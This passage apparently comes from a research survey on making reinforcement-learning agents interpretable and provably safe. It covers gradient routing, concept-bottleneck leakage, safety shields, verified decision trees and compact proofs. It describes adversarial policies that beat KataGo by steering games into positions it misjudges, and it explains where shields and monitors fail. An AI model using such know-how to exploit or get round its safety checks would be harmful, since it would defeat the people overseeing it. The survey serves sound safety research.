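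Cloud and colleagues used this method on an agent in a toy grid with two kinds of target, called Diamond and Ghost. They routed the learning signals so that a different module would learn to reach each kind. Ablating the Ghost module after training steered the agent towards Diamond. The method worked when only 1% of the training data had labels, and it beat methods that used the labels only to correct behaviour. The ablation is direct causal evidence that the two behaviours were divided between modules, but both were simple and specified by the designers.

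The method can work with few labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they routed the signal for the word "California" to a single activation in each of several layers. That activation also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers hadn't routed those words. Absorption is useful for removing a whole topic after labelling a small part of it. But the region also holds more than its label covers, and the designer doesn't choose how much more.

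Removing a region can also damage the rest of the network. When Cloud and colleagues removed a topic from a language model this way, they trained the model briefly afterwards to repair the damage.

### Leakage

The main objection to named parts is leakage, in which a unit named for one concept also carries other information that the agent uses. Suppose a taxi's unit for "road closed" gives 0.88 for a closed ordinary street and 0.95 for a closed pedestrian street. Both values mean "closed", so the unit could be 100% accurate. But the next layer can use the difference to tell the two kinds of street apart, and a person who reads only the unit's label would miss this.

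Some training setups encourage leakage more than others. If g and f are trained together on reward, training can increase the reward by encoding extra information in g's units. LICORICE freezes g while f learns, and Raman and colleagues train g first, so the reward never shapes g directly. But f can still use any extra information in g's output. Raman and colleagues keep the concept predictions as continuous scores "to preserve information rather than rounding", which allows this.

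Rounding each value to 0 or 1 removes the extra information in the taxi example. It can also be used as a test. If rounding makes a trained agent much worse, the agent was probably using more than the yes-or-no answers. Another test is to replace g's estimates with the true concept values. Correct values should help the agent or make no difference, so a fall in reward would suggest that it had relied on something else in the units. The interventions in LICORICE don't show whether the units leak, because Ye and colleagues first disturbed the concept values, and correcting those changes should help either way.

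Cloud and colleagues devised a more direct test, though not for a reinforcement-learning agent. They trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them. They used gradient routing, with a penalty on large values, to try to encode the digits 0 to 4 in the first half of those numbers and 5 to 9 in the second. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct every digit from the second half alone. It succeeded for 5 to 9 but produced almost the same picture for all examples of 0 to 4, so little information about those digits had leaked into the second half. A researcher could test a concept bottleneck in the same way, by training a decoder to identify the type of street from the "road closed" unit, although a failure might only mean that the decoder was too weak.

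A tight limit on information reduces leakage but can also remove what the agent needs. Pravetz's policy receives one of 64 numbers per position, which is at most six bits, and this was too little to play Breakout.

No limit of this kind would have prevented the flaw in Pong. The unit for the opponent's paddle encoded only the paddle's position, but that position was a good substitute for the ball's. Even when every unit matches its label exactly, researchers have to break the usual correlations between concepts to find out how the agent uses each one.

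### Small agents and little planning

Most of these agents were tiny. The modular networks had at most 32 units per hidden layer, while the Leela network in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead has 109 million parameters. The bottleneck agents played simple games. Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing for reinforcement learning on a toy grid, but they also applied the method to a language model with 700 million parameters.

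Nobody appears to have tried connection penalties, concept bottlenecks or gradient routing on a strong planning agent. The closest work is Balloch (2024), *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, which put a concept bottleneck inside a learned world model. On robot data, the bottleneck's units identified concepts such as whether the robot had grasped an object with 91.9% average accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

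It is also unclear which concepts a planner's bottleneck should contain. A chess program may need distinctions that no one has named, such as those Schut and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters, and a bottleneck limited to familiar concepts would discard them. A connection penalty doesn't require naming concepts in advance. Soligo and colleagues suggest that a mild penalty, too weak to produce separate modules, could still make a network easier to analyse after training.

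## What built-in structure can guarantee and interpretation cannot yet

Even if every named unit in an agent matches its label, the agent may do something harmful in a situation nobody tried. The last of the four claims people make when they say they understand an agent is that this won't happen, and researchers need more than test results to show it.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions in independently drawn situations and none is a failure. If its true failure rate is p, a clean record like this has a probability of (1 − p)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

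p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

A rate of 0.03% still allows about 300 failures in a million decisions. Testers would need about 3 million decisions without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million. The bound also stops applying if conditions change, for example if the agent moves to a new city or meets an opponent who looks for its weaknesses.

A guarantee covers every situation of a stated kind, however rare. For example, a proof that "from any starting position in the upper half of the screen, the paddle never misses the ball" covers infinitely many positions. To prove such a claim, someone has to define the situations and the failure exactly. The system also has to be simple enough to reason about, and built-in structure can make it so.

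### Filtering the agent's actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) left the agent's network alone and added structure around it. Their shield is a filter that blocks unsafe actions before they reach the environment. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. An engineer writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "at every step" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic.
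2. The engineer also writes a simplified model of the environment with a finite number of states. The model must allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more.
3. A program treats the rule and the model as a game against the environment. It computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
4. While the agent runs, the shield permits only actions that keep it inside W.

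The last step is

permitted actions = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where g is the shield's current state, l is what it observes, and δ gives the state that follows action a.

One of their tests used a robot in a 9×9 grid with walls and four bombs. The robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The program built this shield in 2 seconds. A second test used a larger grid with another machine moving in it.

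The third step is necessary because the robot can reach a position where it hasn't broken a rule yet but will soon have to. For example, a grid might have a moving machine and a bomb in a dead end with one exit. If the robot is on the bomb and the machine stops in the exit, the robot will have to either stay too long or crash. The program therefore leaves this position out of W, and the shield stops the robot from entering the dead end whenever the machine is close enough to trap it.

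Alshiekh and colleagues also give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Once the inlet valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, letting in up to 2 litres per second. The shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because 93 + 3 × 2 = 99.

The proof concerns only the shield, so it holds no matter how large or opaque the agent's network is. In a driving simulation, a shielded neural network never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. This shield needed only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall.

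However, the shield doesn't make the agent itself safe. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an agent may keep choosing unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them, so the shield has to stay in place after training for the guarantee to hold.

### When the rule or the model is wrong

If water can actually enter the tank at 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The proof is still valid, but only for the tank described in the model. The game that produces the shield counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, so the resulting program isn't designed to handle one.

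The rule has similar limits. A shield can keep a taxi out of pedestrian streets only if someone has written that rule and the shield can identify those streets. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent in the submarine game Seaquest, they read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A real taxi would probably need a second neural network to recognise streets from camera images, and the proof wouldn't cover that network's mistakes.

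Much recent work tries to avoid needing a correct model in advance, though the resulting guarantee is usually weaker. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the environment's probabilities from samples and plans for the worst values consistent with them. The resulting shields are safe with high confidence rather than certainty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to continuous control. Its shield switches to a backup policy when necessary, so engineers can verify the backup, which may be a simple linear controller, instead of the learned policy.

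*ProSh* (2025) and one version of *RECREG* (2026) need no model of the environment and estimate safety with learned components instead. This makes shielding easier to apply, but it brings back the problem of trusting a learned component. The guarantee in *ProSh* depends on how accurate its estimate is, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

Few reinforcement-learning researchers use shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the expertise and engineering needed to build the models, and offers software to reduce both. The included test scenarios are grid worlds with random events and other agents.

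### Policies that a program can check

Another option is to make the policy simple enough to verify. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) replaced a trained network with a decision tree, which selects an action through a series of tests, such as whether a ball's speed is above a threshold.

Their method, VIPER, uses the network as a teacher. In each round, the current tree plays several games, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in every state the tree reached. The program then fits a new tree to the examples collected so far. It samples the examples according to a weight:

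weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward the network would earn from state s, and Q(s, a) is the total if it took action a first. The weight is high where the worst action would lose a lot of reward, such as when the ball is about to pass the paddle in the Atari game Pong. VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score on Pong. An earlier method that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967 nodes.

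Bastani and colleagues proved their strongest result for a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The ball moves in straight lines, and each leaf of the tree always gives the same action. Within each region of the state space, the next state is therefore a linear function of the current one, which standard solvers can handle. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the paddle never misses, however long the game lasts.

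The network had a perfect score over 50 games, and a tree with only 31 nodes also played perfectly. But the solver found a starting position from which the tree could lose. When the ball was near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues added a question at the top of the tree to select a safer action in that situation, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds. By comparison, 50 perfect games are only enough to put the failure rate below about 6%.

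The original network did not lose from that position, so the tree had a flaw that the network did not. A proof about the tree therefore doesn't apply to the network, and the guarantee is useful only if the tree plays in the network's place.

The other results are more limited. Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of Atari Pong's physics, so they couldn't prove that the 769-node tree never loses. Instead, they calculated how far the inputs could change at five chosen states before the tree changed its action. For a pole-balancing task, they proved safety for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics. For a simulated running robot, they built a 9,757-node tree that scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189, but they reported no proof about it.

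*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a tree a program can check may still be too large for a person to follow. Being able to prove properties of an agent is therefore a separate benefit from being able to interpret it. Researchers can read much of the DRC agent's plan, for example, but they can't prove anything about what it will do.

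### Strong Go programs with a persistent weakness

An explicit planner is a different kind of built-in structure. Its plans help monitors predict its moves, and search lets Leela solve nearly all the chess puzzles that its policy network loses the ability to solve. Neither benefit guarantees good decisions.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained only to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They won more than 97% of their games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. These opponents lose to amateurs, but they beat KataGo by steering the game towards positions it misjudges, usually ones in which a group of its stones forms a loop and is about to be captured.

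Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was already in use, because KataGo's developer had added examples of the weakness to its training. For the second, the researchers put a program through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. For the third, they trained a program with a transformer in place of the usual convolutional network. They then trained new attackers against each program.

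| Defence | Search per move (visits) | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the weakness, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Examples of the weakness, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same program, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

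All but the first of these attackers exploited some version of the looped group. The defended programs usually beat the attackers they had trained against, but small variations on those attacks could still defeat them. More search made some attacks much less effective (fourth row) but did not remove the weakness.

KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so its search can't reach impossible positions as MuZero's can. The problem is more likely in how the network evaluates the positions the search reaches. The transformer's failure rules out convolutional layers as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that choose moves the way it does.

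These results also show why a long record of success isn't a guarantee. KataGo's record comes from positions in ordinary games, whereas an attacker chooses the positions. The 0.03% calculation assumes nobody does this.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Defenders of post-hoc interpretability can reasonably reply that researchers who know how a network works should be able to use that knowledge to prove something about it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for 151 small transformers that return the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, based on the dimensions given.

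There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove a network's accuracy by trying them all. A compact proof replaces most of that work with an explanation. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head puts about 3.4 times as much weight on a number as on the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. To turn this account into a proof, they assumed that everything it left unexplained lowered accuracy as much as possible.

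| Proof | Knowledge it uses | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and which parts matter | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | The full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about 4 million times less computation than brute force because it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues proved that a network that is correct on the relevant sequences of this kind is also correct on the rest. The shortest proofs guarantee much less, because the networks don't follow the explanation exactly. The bounds tended to be tighter for networks that followed it more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

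This is impressive because it derives a result that anyone can check from a description of a trained network. But these bounds concern average accuracy. A proven accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 790,000 inputs, and an engineer worried about one disastrous action needs to know which inputs those are. The method can use other performance measures, including safety, if they can be stated formally.

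The main obstacle to larger networks is that small unexplained errors add up. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) bounds the error after layer l by

ε_l ≤ K_l·ε_{l−1} + e_l

where K_l is the most that the layer can magnify an existing error and e_l is the error it adds. Suppose K is 2 in every layer of a 15-layer network such as Leela. An initial error of 0.001 could then grow to about 33, even if the layers added none of their own. In practice, errors often cancel, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone understands why they do.

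There has been some progress. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained strong bounds for many small networks trained on algebraic operations. Many of the networks for which the method failed turned out not to fit the proposed explanation, so the failed proofs were informative too. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how to generate proofs automatically from learned features. In its main experiments, on a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were meaningful for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model.

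Other recent work proves that an explanation holds for a range of inputs, not just the ones researchers examined. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) finds parts of a network that provably agree with the whole network across a continuous region of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends observations about attention from one input to a bounded set of similar inputs.

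Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested sparse replacements for parts of language models, similar to those Lin and colleagues built for Leela. They bounded how far a replacement could differ from the original when words were swapped for synonyms. Special training lowered the bound by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Even so, they could guarantee that a feature would stay among the 20 most active for only two or three of those 20. GPT-2 itself may be part of the reason, since it changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym. Ladner and Althoff examined each layer on its own because the available tools can't yet handle the full model.

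None of these proofs concerns an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The DRC agent may be the best candidate, because researchers have traced its planning to particular weights, but a useful bound on its behaviour is probably a long way off. Their account leaves more than half of the variation unexplained even in the box-movement channels, and a compact proof would have to treat the unexplained part as harmful. Errors could also compound over the network's three ticks before each action.

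### Which structures provide assurance

| Structure | What it can guarantee | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | The agent never breaks a written rule | A model that covers the real environment, and correct observations |
| Verified decision tree | The policy has a stated property from every starting state in a set | Correct physics, and the tree itself choosing the actions |
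| Missing connection | An input with no path to an action can't affect it directly | No other input carrying the same information |
| Concept bottleneck | Only the values of its units can affect the action | For the labels to describe those values fully, no leakage |
| Explicit planner | The action follows from the search by a known rule | Nothing further, but the action may still be bad |

Missing connections and bottlenecks give real but narrow guarantees. If designers remove the opponent's paddle from a Pong agent's inputs, we know without running an experiment that the agent can't follow the paddle. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will play well or safely. A board-shaped layout and attention weights guarantee even less, since they don't rule out any particular behaviour.

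No structure in the table can guarantee that an agent has learned the intended goal. Alshiekh and colleagues' shields enforce rules against bad events, such as entering a forbidden square. A shield could keep the maze-solving mouse out of the top-right corner, but the mouse could obey that rule without ever reaching the cheese.
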